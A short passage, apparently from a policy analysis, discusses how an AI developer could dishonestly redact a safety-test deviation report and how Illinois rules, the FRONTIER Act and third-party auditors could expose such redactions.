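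A less honest developer might also redact the manager's motive, claiming it is business strategy, and the 38% figure, claiming that publishing it would endanger the public. Readers would then learn only that staff had missed a test, which they could easily mistake for a paperwork error. In Illinois, the emergency agency and the attorney general would have the same redacted page. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could compare that page with the full text and see what the developer had hidden.

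Until Illinois gives its officials the full text, the auditor can state whether the redactions hide anything important, as METR did in its report on four developers. An Illinois auditor signs before the developer redacts, so the audit contract would have to let the auditor see the public version and add this statement before publication. If the redactions were dishonest, the auditor would need only one sentence, such as "The redactions make this deviation appear less serious than we found it to be."
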